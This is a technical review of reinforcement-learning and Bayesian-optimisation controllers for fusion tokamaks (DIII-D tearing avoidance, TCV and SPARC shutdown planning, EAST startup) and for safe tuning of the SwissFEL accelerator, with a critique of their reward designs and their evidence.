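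Once an island is big enough, it causes its own growth. Pressure differences drive part of the plasma's current. An island evens out the pressure around it, which removes some of that current and makes the island larger. Benjamin, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes*, describe how this can end in a disruption. Drag slows the rotating island until it stops, after which it grows faster and overlaps with other islands. They attribute 18% of DIII-D's disruptions to islands that stopped rotating.

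Operators still want high pressure because it produces more fusion. They usually state it as normalised pressure, which adjusts for magnetic field strength and plasma current. In *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation*, Bardoczi, Richner and colleagues (2024) found that the risk of tearing on DIII-D rises steeply once normalised pressure passes 2.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to reach high plasma pressure without tearing. Their conditions were similar to those planned for the ITER reactor, with a low safety factor and slow rotation, both of which make a disruption more likely.

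### A predictor in place of a simulator

The team labelled past DIII-D data according to whether magnetic sensors had detected tearing. It then trained a network to predict the normalised pressure and a "tearability" score 25 milliseconds ahead. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that tearing is more likely.

The agent observes profiles of electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure, each measured at 33 points between the plasma's centre and its edge. It then sets the shape of the plasma's upper half and the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it. DIII-D's conventional control system calculates the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams. It also keeps the safety factor near the plasma's edge at about 3 and limits the twisting force from the beams.

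For each training step, the program picked a set of profiles at random from past experiments. The agent chose a beam power and plasma shape, the predictor estimated the pressure and tearability 25 milliseconds ahead, and the program calculated the reward. As Seo and colleagues describe it, each step was a separate decision rather than part of a simulated discharge. The agent could therefore learn to act slightly before an instability, but not to give up pressure now to have more options a second later.

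The predictor learned from data and does not solve equations for the plasma. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) is therefore misleading when it says that the team first developed the controller in a simulation of plasma physics.

### A reward with a cliff

Writing βN for the predicted normalised pressure, T for the predicted tearability and k for a threshold that the designer chooses, the reward is

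$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With k = 0.5, it takes these values:

| Predicted tearability | Reward at pressure 2 | Reward at pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

At a pressure of 2, raising tearability from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the agent's reward by 2.01. The lost pressure reward accounts for 2 of this, and the penalty for exceeding the threshold accounts for 0.01. Above the threshold, pressure adds nothing to the reward, so the agent can gain only by reducing tearability. It therefore learns to get below the threshold before raising the pressure.

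This prioritizes safety more strictly than the shower example, where enough reward elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. Pressure is always positive, so in a single decision any action with tearability below the threshold gets a higher reward than any action above it. If no action is below the threshold, the one with the lowest tearability is best.

The agent gains nothing from a safety margin, because a tearability of 0.10 earns no more reward than 0.49. If more beam power raises both pressure and tearability, the best policy therefore operates just below the threshold k. A barrier-shaped penalty, like the ones in the TCV shutdown case below, starts to reduce the reward before the agent reaches the limit. With a hard threshold, the designer has to build any margin into k.

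### One discharge per threshold

Seo and colleagues trained controllers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The table compares one DIII-D discharge for each with two under conventional control:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
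| Learned, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |

The k = 0.5 controller kept the estimated tearability just below 0.5 until the end and achieved a higher total pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge. The k = 0.7 controller pushed the pressure harder during the first 3.5 seconds. Tearability then rose to about 0.7 and did not come back down, although the plasma survived.

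Seo and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs to be moderate. Their reasoning makes sense, but the results don't establish this conclusion, because each setting was tested in only one discharge and the riskiest setting also succeeded.

The k = 0.7 discharge also shows that tearability is not a literal probability. A plasma with a 70% chance of tearing in every 25 milliseconds would have about a six in a million chance (0.3¹⁰) of lasting a quarter of a second, but this one lasted much longer. A designer therefore can't derive k from an acceptable rate of disruptions and has to find a good value by trial.

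### The minimum power that training left out

The most cautious controller, with k = 0.2, failed because of a minimum beam power that its training did not include. It kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the discharge, often by commanding very little beam power. The team had separately set the minimum, which overrode any lower command from the policy, because a plasma with too little heating can drop out of its high-confinement state and lose much of its ability to hold heat.

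Later analysis of the discharge with the predictor shows a warning 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The controller tried to reduce the beam power further in response, but the power was already at the minimum, and the instability followed.

The minimum beam power was a hard limit that protected the plasma's confinement, but here it interfered with keeping the plasma stable. This affected the controller especially because its low threshold favoured low power, so it often reached the minimum. The limit may also have made the policy's choice of shape less suitable. The policy chose beam power and shape together, so when the control system raised the power to the minimum, the plasma had a shape chosen for a lower power.

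Applying the same minimum during training would have been simple, and the agent could then have learned which shape works best at minimum power. But because each training step was a single decision, it still would not have learned to avoid getting stuck there. It is also uncertain whether less power would have saved this plasma. The predictor's estimates suggest so, but nobody could test it, and Seo and colleagues note that lowering the pressure can sometimes cause tearing.

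Later controllers from the Princeton group run in a shared framework, which Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. After the controllers calculate their commands, the framework limits each one to a minimum and maximum. It also sends no command when an essential input is faulty or two controllers disagree, though Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

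The framework alone doesn't prevent another k = 0.2 failure, because its limits are still outside the policy. One of its controllers avoids the problem by taking the hardware limits as inputs and calculating the best commands within them. The framework has also run a newer reinforcement learning controller for pressure, trained with a physics code instead of a fitted predictor.

### Why the disruption count is weak evidence

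Before the team switched on the learned controller, every discharge in the session disrupted except the one with the low pressure target. Afterwards, only two disrupted, one of which was the k = 0.2 discharge. The other had 1.8 megawatts of added microwave heating, and its plasma current control failed at 3.1 seconds for reasons unrelated to the policy. Tearability briefly exceeded the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low.

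Chance plays a big part in tearing, which could explain some of this apparently large improvement. Bardoczi and colleagues studied 144 DIII-D discharges in the same kind of scenario and found that tearing started at random times, at a constant rate, much like radioactive decay. The plasmas that became unstable did so an average of about two seconds after reaching full pressure. At this rate, 61% of identical plasmas under identical control would last one second without tearing, and 22% would last three.

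The rate of tearing mode onset may not be constant under all conditions. *The onset distribution of rotating m,n=2,1 tearing modes*, an analysis of more than 13,000 discharges, found that the risk rises during the discharge when the safety factor is low. Even so, luck could explain much of why a handful of discharges avoided tearing modes.

The way the team grouped the discharges also favours the controller. The "before" group includes discharges in which tearing began before the controller was due to start, while the plasmas in the "after" group had survived long enough for the controller to take over. A medical trial would have the same problem if its untreated group included patients who died while waiting for the drug.

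All the discharges without learned control came first, so anything else that changed during the session, such as the condition of the walls, could also have affected the result. Alternating between the two kinds of control would have made the comparison fairer.

Seo and colleagues reply that each discharge contains many control decisions and so counts for more than a single data point. This is a reasonable argument when assessing whether the policy responds sensibly to changing conditions, but it doesn't help much with the disruption count, since each plasma can disrupt only once.

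### Optimising against a learned predictor

An agent can exploit errors in a fitted predictor, as it can in a simulator, and here no equations constrain the predictions far from the data. If the network wrongly predicts low tearability for an unusual combination of high power and extreme shape, training pushes the agent towards that combination.

Seo and colleagues checked that the inputs in their controlled discharges fell within the ranges of the training data. This check is useful, but it can miss new combinations of inputs that are each within range. They also tested the policy's decisions on 1,000 samples from past experiments. The policy reduced tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and increased pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These figures come from the same predictor that supplied the reward, so they show that training worked but don't establish that the predictor was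 right. The estimate that the k = 0.5 plasma stayed below its threshold also comes from that predictor. The independent evidence is that magnetic sensors detected no tearing in that discharge.

Measurement errors are a further problem because the reward drops sharply at the tearability threshold k. When the team changed the electron temperature readings by 10%, tearability changed by about 10% on average, and a 10% change in the density readings changed it by about 20%. If these are relative changes, a plasma that scores 0.45 could score 0.54 with accurate readings. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, its reward would then be −0.04 instead of 2.

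Seo and colleagues point out that the trend in tearability over time stayed much the same despite these errors. But the reward depends on whether tearability is above or below the threshold, so the agent can still make the wrong choice if the trend is right but the level is wrong. The test also covered only the predictor. The policy reads the profiles directly and could respond differently to faulty readings.

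### Redirecting microwaves instead of cutting power

The Princeton group's next tearing controller kept a learned predictor but replaced the learned policy with a fixed rule. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the predictor on 6,050 discharges, of which 1,476 had tearing. The predictor estimates the probability of tearing within a period the user chooses. The team left the magnetic signals it had used to label the data out of the predictor's inputs, so that the network could not rely on them.

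The controller aims microwave beams at the q = 2 surface, where they drive current to replace what an island would remove. The first microwave source switches to this surface when the predicted probability passes 10%, and the second joins it at 20%. Otherwise, the sources drive current elsewhere in the plasma to maintain its high performance. In *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues argue that aiming at the q = 2 surface all the time would also work but use more power than necessary.

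This response also makes false alarms less harmful. A false alarm here diverts some microwaves for a while, whereas in the 2024 experiment it could reduce beam power and therefore pressure. Benjamin and colleagues report that the predictor caught 90% of tearing instabilities with a false alarm rate of 20%. If those rates apply to whole discharges, about four in ten alarms would be false, because most discharges never tear.

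Farre-Kaga and colleagues tested the system in 11 discharges, in a different high-performance scenario from the ITER-like one. Without control, the reference plasma developed a tearing mode at 2.7 seconds. In three later discharges under the same unstable conditions, the controller redirected the microwaves and the team reported no tearing. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues say in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that they held everything else constant. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one in 2024, though it is still small.

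The predictor was right in nine of the 11 discharges (82%). Both failures came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability triggered the tearing. The nine successes include the three controlled discharges, in which the predictor predicted tearing and none occurred. The controller could have prevented the tearing, or the prediction could have been a false alarm.

The last of those three may not have been completely free of tearing either. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) applied an automatic pattern detector to it and flagged tearing activity that returned at 3.4 seconds, after the microwaves had suppressed it. Farre-Kaga and colleagues counted tearing only if the magnetic signal stayed above a set strength for 50 milliseconds, so weaker activity might not have met their definition.

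In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to predict how long a plasma would last before tearing. After each discharge, they used the difference between the predicted and actual times to adjust later predictions. They then used Bayesian optimisation, the method compared with the learned policy at ARES, to choose where to aim the microwaves next. Four of eight discharges stayed stable, about twice the historical rate for that configuration. This approach can fix a predictor's errors with very little new data, but it uses one setting for the whole discharge, so it can't respond while the plasma is changing.

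The same paper criticises the 2024 controller for avoiding tearing by reducing beam power and adding torque, the twisting force that makes the plasma rotate. The objection about power is fair, since less power generally means less pressure, but the one about torque doesn't apply because Seo and colleagues deliberately kept the torque low.

### Controlling rotation

Another option is to control a physical cause of tearing instead of a predicted risk. Bardoczi and colleagues found that most tearing in the ITER-like scenario begins when the q = 1 and q = 2 surfaces rotate at nearly the same speed. *Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes via machine learning-based gas flow controller* proposes having an ordinary PID controller adjust gas flow to keep the difference above 0.8 kilohertz. Its developers have so far worked on it offline. Engineers can check this target against measurements more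 easily than they can check a tearability score.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton used reinforcement learning to control the whole rotation profile. They trained 25 predictive models on data from about 18,000 discharges, then used one at random for each episode of the controller's training. Like domain randomisation, this makes the models' mistakes harder to exploit, because an action that benefits from an error in one model will often do badly in the others. It doesn't help with errors that all 25 models share.

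The reward was the negative sum of the squared differences between the actual and target rotation at 33 points in the plasma. The policy controlled the power and torque of the beams, the gas flow and the microwave power.

In a DIII-D discharge, the policy responded to changes in the target but left a steady error. Sonker and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sensors. The models had learned from smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after a discharge, while the policy had to use the noisier estimates available during it. The team had tried to train a model on those noisier estimates, but it did not learn well. The policy's inputs also lacked a running total of past errors, the kind of integral term that reduced tracking errors in the EXL-50U simulations. Rotation near the plasma's centre also jumped at one point for reasons the team could not identify.

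More data would not necessarily have solved these problems. The training discharges covered more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D several times, so the older ones came from a somewhat different machine. Some of the microwave sources and beams also malfunctioned during the experiment.

The Princeton group has since worked on that last problem. In a May 2026 talk, *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein presented ECHO, a controller that responds when a microwave source fails during a discharge. It changes the aim and power of the other sources to keep the heating where it should be. Benjamin and colleagues consider the basic idea of learned tearing control proven and say the next step is stress-testing, but they warn that a power plant may not have the sensors, beams and microwave sources that all these controllers depend on.

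## Shutting a plasma down on TCV

A group led by Allen Wang of MIT used reinforcement learning before the discharge to plan how TCV should shut a plasma down, whereas the tearing controllers on DIII-D adjusted the plasma while it was running. The team programmed the finished plan into TCV's conventional control system by hand, so people could inspect it first. No learned policy acted in real time, whereas Degrave and colleagues had used one to control the same machine.

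### Several limits at once

A disruption does more damage when the plasma carries more current and energy, so operators end a discharge by reducing both, but this often brings the plasma closer to disrupting. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, in which most disruptions happened during shutdown. Raising the current there from 3 to 3.5 million amperes (MA) increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

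One limit concerns density. Physicists use the Greenwald fraction,

$$f = \frac{n\,\pi a^2}{I}$$

where n is the electron density in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, a is the plasma's minor radius (half its width) in metres and I is its current in MA. Plasmas tend to disrupt as f approaches 1. Particles leave a plasma slowly, so if the current halves before many have left, a plasma at 0.6 goes to nearly 1.2. Shrinking the plasma doesn't help by itself, because the same particles then fill a smaller space and n rises as fast as a² falls.

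Shrinking also lowers the safety factor near the edge, which is roughly proportional to a²/I. If a plasma becomes 20% narrower at the same current, its safety factor falls by about 36%, and a low safety factor lets other instabilities grow. The plasma may also move away from the metal wall. The wall helps hold a tall plasma in place because any movement of the plasma induces currents in the metal that oppose the movement.

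The stored energy also has to fall as the current does. Poloidal beta, which compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field from its own current, is proportional to energy divided by current squared, so halving the current without reducing the energy quadruples it. Operators can reduce the energy by cutting the heating, but then the plasma drops out of its high-confinement state and suddenly loses a lot of energy. *Scenario optimization for the tokamak ramp-down phase in RAPTOR* (Van Mulders et al., 2024) found that keeping some heating on for a while after the plasma leaves this state prevents its edge from radiating away its heat and collapsing.

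### A penalty that starts before the limit

The group first worked on SPARC, a tokamak that the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the project's funders, is building. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to bring SPARC's current from 8.7 MA to below 2 MA, a level at which existing tokamaks have operated safely. The policy chose how fast to change the current, heating, fuelling and shape. Its reward at each step was

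$$r = G + \left(-1+\frac{4}{e^{I/2}+2+e^{-I/2}}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{8} b_i$$

The bonus G is 1 when the current is at or below 2 MA and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets guides the agent towards lower current, rising from −0.95 at 8.7 MA to −0.72 at 5 MA and −0.21 at 2 MA. Without it, an agent that had never reached the goal would get no credit for coming closer.

The b terms are penalties for eight quantities with limits, including the Greenwald fraction and poloidal beta. Each has the form

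$$b_i=\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(z_i)\bigr)=-\ln\bigl(1+e^{z_i}\bigr)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^(−z)), and z_i depends on the quantity divided by its limit. Wang and colleagues describe a penalty that is close to zero far from the limit and falls steeply near it. (The printed formula uses the ratio itself for z, apart from clipping extreme values. Taken literally, that gives −0.69 at zero and −1.31 at the limit, which is hardly steep, so the program presumably rescales the ratio as well.)

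The table shows the shape with an invented rescaling, z = 20 × (ratio − 1), capped at 5. It compares this barrier with a fixed penalty of 2 for exceeding the limit:

| Quantity as a share of its limit | Barrier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.13 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 110% | −2.13 | −2 |
| 150% | −5.01 | −2 |

Like the tearing reward on DIII-D, the fixed penalty gives an agent no reason to keep a margin, so a small error in the model can put the real plasma over the limit. The barrier penalizes the agent for coming close to the limit, so the agent keeps a margin unless the extra speed earns more reward than the barrier takes away. The barrier also gives the agent a reason to bring a plasma at 150% of the limit back to 110%, whereas the fixed penalty is the same at both.

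The idea comes from an older optimisation method in which the penalty becomes infinite at the limit, so the search never crosses it. An infinite penalty would wreck the training of a neural network, so Wang and colleagues capped theirs. Enough reward elsewhere can therefore outweigh the capped penalty.

Unlike the constrained formulation, the barrier doesn't let the designer specify how much violation is acceptable. The designer has to choose its height and steepness, then check how often the policy breaks the limits. But the barrier works better when no policy can meet a limit. Wang and colleagues found that their policy broke the strictest limit on how fast the stored energy could change, even when they increased the penalty. They suspect that the sudden drop out of high confinement sometimes makes this limit physically impossible to meet. An algorithm that raises the penalty until the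 constraint holds would then keep raising it indefinitely, and the penalty would eventually outweigh everything else in the reward.

### Typing in new limits

Nobody knows exactly where many of these limits lie, and operators learn more about them with each campaign. Wang and colleagues therefore made the limits an input to the policy. In each training episode, the program drew a new set of limits, including a maximum Greenwald fraction between 0.5 and 0.8, and gave them to the policy along with the state of the plasma. The penalties used the same values, so the policy learned to act under any combination of limits within the sampled ranges.

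Afterwards, an operator can enter new limits, run the policy in a simulator and record its actions as a plan. This takes seconds and needs no retraining. The operator can build a library of plans for different conditions and check each one in a more accurate simulator before using it on the machine. The operator can also use this method to find which limits matter most. For SPARC, the shutdown time depended strongly on the limit for internal inductance, which measures how concentrated the current is in the plasma's centre. A concentrated current makes vertical control harder, so a better vertical control system should allow faster shutdowns.

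A fixed plan cannot respond to surprises, however. Wang and colleagues tested a policy and a fixed plan in a simulator called RAPTOR. The policy received new readings throughout and mostly stayed within the limits, apart from a small violation of the inductance limit at the end and some brief spikes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the simulator's numerics. The fixed plan violated the inductance limit significantly. Both had been trained in a simplified model fitted to 336 RAPTOR runs, so even this was a fairly easy test, because a real tokamak would differ from the training model in more ways.

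### A model with five relevant examples

For TCV, the group replaced the simulated data with real discharges. It had 442 past shutdowns and used 311 to train the model and 131 to check it. Only five came from the high-pressure, high-density plasmas that the group wanted to shut down, and all five were incomplete.

A neural network would normally need thousands of discharges to learn how a plasma evolves. Wang and colleagues reduced this by building known physics into the model. For the stored energy W, they started with a simple balance:

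$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\frac{W}{\tau}+P_{\text{current}}-P_{\text{radiated}}+P_{\text{heating}}$$

The confinement time τ sets how quickly energy leaks out. The P terms are heating by the plasma's own current, energy lost as radiation, and heating from outside. A similar equation describes the density. Neural networks supply only the parts that physicists cannot easily calculate, such as the radiated power. For τ, the model uses a standard formula with fitted coefficients, and a network can adjust the result by at most 25% up or down, which limits how far an agent can exploit that network's mistakes.

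The team then adjusted the confinement formulas using 44 discharges at lower current, without setting any aside for testing. The model could simulate about 10,000 shutdowns a second on one graphics processor. On the 131 test discharges, its errors were mostly within tens of percent but could be large in the worst 5%.

The agent trained on many random versions of this model. Half of the simulated plasmas started in the high-confinement state. The simulations also varied in starting current, energy and density, confinement times, radiated power, and how accurately the machine followed commands. The team based some of these ranges on past errors and guessed others. The policy's only input was the time since the shutdown began, so it could not adjust to each plasma, and training had to find one plan that worked for nearly all of them.

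The reward was simpler than the one for SPARC and had no barrier:

$$r=-c_{t}-c_W W-c_I I-c_{\text{soft}}\sum_i s_i-c_{\text{hard}}\sum_j h_j$$

The first three terms penalise time, energy and current until the plasma reaches the goal of 40 kA and 0.5 kilojoules (kJ). The others penalise breaking limits. In a preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that the weights for the last four discharges were 5 for time, 1,000 for a soft limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 0.8, and 50,000 for a hard limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 1. Even the hard limits are only penalties during training, and nothing enforces them on the machine.

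Unlike in the shower example, the agent cannot escape these negative rewards by failing early, because only reaching the goal stops them before time runs out.

A limit's penalty applies only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas break it. Wang and colleagues argue that protecting every simulated plasma would make the shutdown too slow, which is also risky. The 5% rule is close to limiting the probability of a violation directly. But if the program checks each moment separately, more than 5% of the plasmas can break a limit at some point without triggering the penalty, as long as no more than 5% do so at the same moment.

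### Nine discharges

Two discharges with the existing shutdown plan came first, and both disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ. The nine experimental discharges followed:

| Discharge | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First optimised plan | Reached the goal, then disrupted; poor position control |
| 2 and 3 | Debugging | Used to find a software fault |
| 4 | Fault fixed | Lost vertical control and disrupted |
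| 5 | Position errors added to training | Reached low current and energy; current spiked at the very end |
| 6 and 7 | Model and plan retrained | Ended below 40 kA without disrupting |
| 8 and 9 | Starting current raised from 140 to 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA without disrupting |

The software fault came from an old part of TCV's control software, not from the learned plan. When this code prepared the plasma's intended horizontal position, it added a term proportional to 1/I². That term grows about twelvefold as the current I falls from 140 to 40 kA, which may be why it caused trouble during shutdown.

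After the fault was fixed, the fourth discharge showed a weakness in the plan itself. The agent had trained on simulated plasmas whose distance from the inner wall was exactly as planned. On TCV, a small error in this gap made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the control system lost the plasma. The reward penalised fast growth of the instability, but the agent never encountered the gap error that caused it during training.

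Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training. The new plans shrank the plasma less, which kept it closer to the outer wall, where the metal could steady it if it drifted outwards. In the sixth discharge, the gap errors were similar to those in the fourth, but the plasma's stability hardly changed, even though it was taller. When the gap error was close to zero, the plasma in the fourth discharge was the more stable one, so the plan that failed would have looked better in a comparison that assumed TCV would follow both plans perfectly.

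The team had also retrained the model between these discharges, so the added gap errors might not explain the whole improvement. The team therefore compared the two plans using a physics calculation that doesn't use the learned model. With errors of up to about 1.5 cm in the plasma's minor radius, the newer plan was more stable almost throughout. This check requires only the planned shapes, so offline planning makes it possible to do it before a discharge. But people have to think of an error before they can check for it, and the team had inspected the fourth plan too.

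Retraining between run days also made the shutdowns faster. The existing plan first held the current steady while reducing the heating to let the density fall. The agent's early plans were similar, but by the seventh discharge, the agent's plan could reduce the current immediately without hitting the density limit. Retraining both the model and the plan took less than ten hours on one graphics processor.

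This loop partly addresses the problem of optimising against a learned predictor, because running a plan that exploits the model's errors produces data where the model is wrong. However, the machine has to withstand the mistakes, and while TCV can, SPARC might not withstand many.

### Predictions made beforehand

The last two discharges tested whether the model could predict shutdowns from a higher current. Tokamak operators usually raise the current in steps, and at each step they need a shutdown plan for plasmas they have never produced. Wang and colleagues had no data from TCV shutdowns from 170 kA at comparable pressure and density. They calculated their published range of predictions before the discharges, so they could not fit the model to the results.

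In the ninth discharge, the measurements mostly fell within the predicted range, and the predictions for energy and density were accurate. The machine controlled the plasma's shape poorly, which caused errors in the predicted safety factor, and the plasma left its high-confinement state earlier than expected. The eighth discharge went further outside the predictions because a heating beam lost power and a tearing instability was already present when the shutdown began, and the training included neither problem. That plasma still shut down without disrupting, which suggests that the plan had some margin but is little evidence that the model was accurate.

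### How much better than before

Wang and colleagues compared the experimental discharges with the five earlier high-pressure ones in their database. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the discharges together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the groups so well. The preprint gives these p-values:

| Measured at the end of the plasma | Without the two debugging discharges | With them |
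|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Stored energy | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |

The reduction in energy is statistically significant with or without the debugging discharges, but the reduction in current is significant only without them. These values match a one-sided test with five comparison discharges. If the team used that test, then of the 35 possible pairings of an experimental discharge with a comparison discharge, the experimental one ended with less energy in 34 and less current in 30. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new plans being worse, would double the p-value for current to 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

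Leaving out discharges with a known software fault is reasonable, but the team kept the first discharge, which had the same fault. The team also counted the fifth discharge favourably. A separate software problem made its current spike at the end, and the team used the lowest current reached before the spike because it expected future machines to have protection against such spikes. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and tokamaks change from day to day, for example with the condition of the walls.

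It is also unclear how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues note that the plans were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. Other optimisers can also work. *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns via probabilistic machine learning* (Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used a method based on Bayesian optimisation to design shutdowns on DIII-D that kept the plasma under control down to much lower current and energy than usual. However, those were low-performance plasmas, and the method adjusted only three variables.

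### Planning the start of a discharge

Engineers at the company Next Step Fusion, several of whom worked on the DIII-D shape policies, have applied offline planning to the start of a discharge. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a physics simulator of EAST. A designer gives the policy the desired current, density and shape, and the simulation produces a sequence of coil currents and fuelling rates.

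The policy has to turn a small plasma resting against the wall into a diverted one. Holding the small plasma steady already earns a substantial reward, so an agent might never try the risky transition. To encourage it, the team added 1 to the reward at every step after the transition, while all the other components together are worth at most 1. Around the transition, the policy stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. Adishchev and colleagues think this makes the transition smoother, but the bonus was also large enough that missing the shape target for a while reduced the agent's reward only slightly.

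In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy diverted the plasma in 86% and kept it diverted to the end in 58%. Most failures involved high current in a narrow plasma, which the team believes may be impossible without extra heating. If so, designers can learn the machine's limits from these failures, though some could be due to shortcomings in the policy.

In the three successful runs that the team describes in detail, the safety factor at the plasma's centre settled between 0.5 and 0.6. In a real tokamak, a value that far below 1 usually sets off repeated instabilities in the core. Training ended an episode if the safety factor fell too low at the edge, but there was no such rule for the centre, so anyone inspecting one of these plans would need to check the central value.

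## Tuning SwissFEL, HIPA and AWAKE within safety limits

At the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, optimisers tried new settings on two working accelerators, where a bad setting could shut off the beam or damage equipment. The agents in the earlier cases explored in a simulator or a fitted model.

These experiments used Bayesian optimisation. Like reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to raise a score, but it looks for one good setting instead of a policy, and it assumes that trying one setting doesn't affect the result of the next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, point out that this simpler problem allows simpler algorithms with stronger guarantees. This report covers Bayesian optimisation because it supplies the best-developed safe exploration methods used on accelerators.

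### A model with error bars

Suppose an operator has measured the beam loss at three settings of a magnet. Many smooth curves pass close to those three points. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that, in effect, averages over all of them. For any untried setting, it gives the mean of the curves and a standard deviation, which measures how much they differ. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and grows farther away, where the curves spread out.

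The designer has to specify how smooth the model's curves are, usually by choosing a length scale. This is roughly how far a setting has to move before the loss can change a lot.

Sui and colleagues used this model in an algorithm called SafeOpt. They had in mind problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can hurt someone. On an accelerator it works like this:

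1. Start from a setting that operators already know is safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements of the objective, and another to each quantity that has a limit.
3. Allow only settings whose pessimistic prediction meets every limit.
4. Among the allowed settings, find those that could be the best, and those near the edge that could show more settings to be safe.
5. Measure whichever of these is most uncertain, then return to step 2.

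For example, let the loss limit be 10 and the pessimistic prediction be the mean plus two standard deviations:

| Setting | Mean | Deviation | Pessimistic prediction | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 2 | 11 | No |
| B, after measurements nearby | 7 | 1.5 | 10 | Yes |

The model's mean prediction for B is 7, well below the limit. SafeOpt rules B out at first only because that prediction is too uncertain. B becomes available once nearby measurements reduce the deviation to 1.5, provided they don't also raise the mean.

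This is why step 4 includes settings near the edge. Measuring next to B may not improve the objective, but it can show that more settings are safe, including better ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version that only looked for the best allowed setting, and that version sometimes got stuck at a mediocre one. SafeOpt can get stuck too, since it never crosses an unsafe region to reach a better safe one.

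### What the theorem requires

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every measurement in the whole run is safe. The proof needs a safe starting point, bounded noise, a function that stays the same throughout, and a correct bound on how rough that function is. It also needs a much wider margin than two standard deviations. The required number of deviations is the square root of

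$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where B is the bound on roughness, γ_t measures how much t measurements can reveal about the function, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ at 5% and γ_t at only 1, the second term alone requires a margin of about 90 deviations at the first measurement and 360 at the hundredth. An optimiser with that margin would hardly leave its starting point, so in practice people pick a much smaller number. The theorem is then a good reason to expect the method to work, but it no longer covers the run.

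### Forty settings at SwissFEL

SwissFEL, one of PSI's two machines, produces X-ray pulses by sending electrons through undulators, rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle. Operators adjust many settings to maximize the energy of each pulse.

SafeOpt has to check every point on a grid of possible settings. With ten values per setting, five settings give 100,000 points and 40 settings give 10⁴⁰. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoided this by searching along one line at a time. Their program makes small changes around the best point so far to estimate which direction improves the objective. It then runs SafeOpt along a line in that direction and starts again from the best point it found. All the measurements stay in one model, so the search along each line also uses data from earlier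 lines.

However, a search along a straight line can miss safe routes. If the safe region is U-shaped, SafeOpt can follow the bend from one arm to the other, while a straight line between the arms runs through unsafe settings. Kirschner and colleagues think this matters little when the best settings are far from the limits.

Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues list the 40 settings in *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*: 24 target positions for the beam, five focusing magnets and 11 undulator gaps. One run with all 40 reached a good pulse energy in about 800 steps, or 15 minutes. In a separate comparison with 24 settings, the line method without limits was faster than Nelder–Mead, one of the simpler optimisers from the ARES comparison, and reached a higher final energy, though each method was run only twice.

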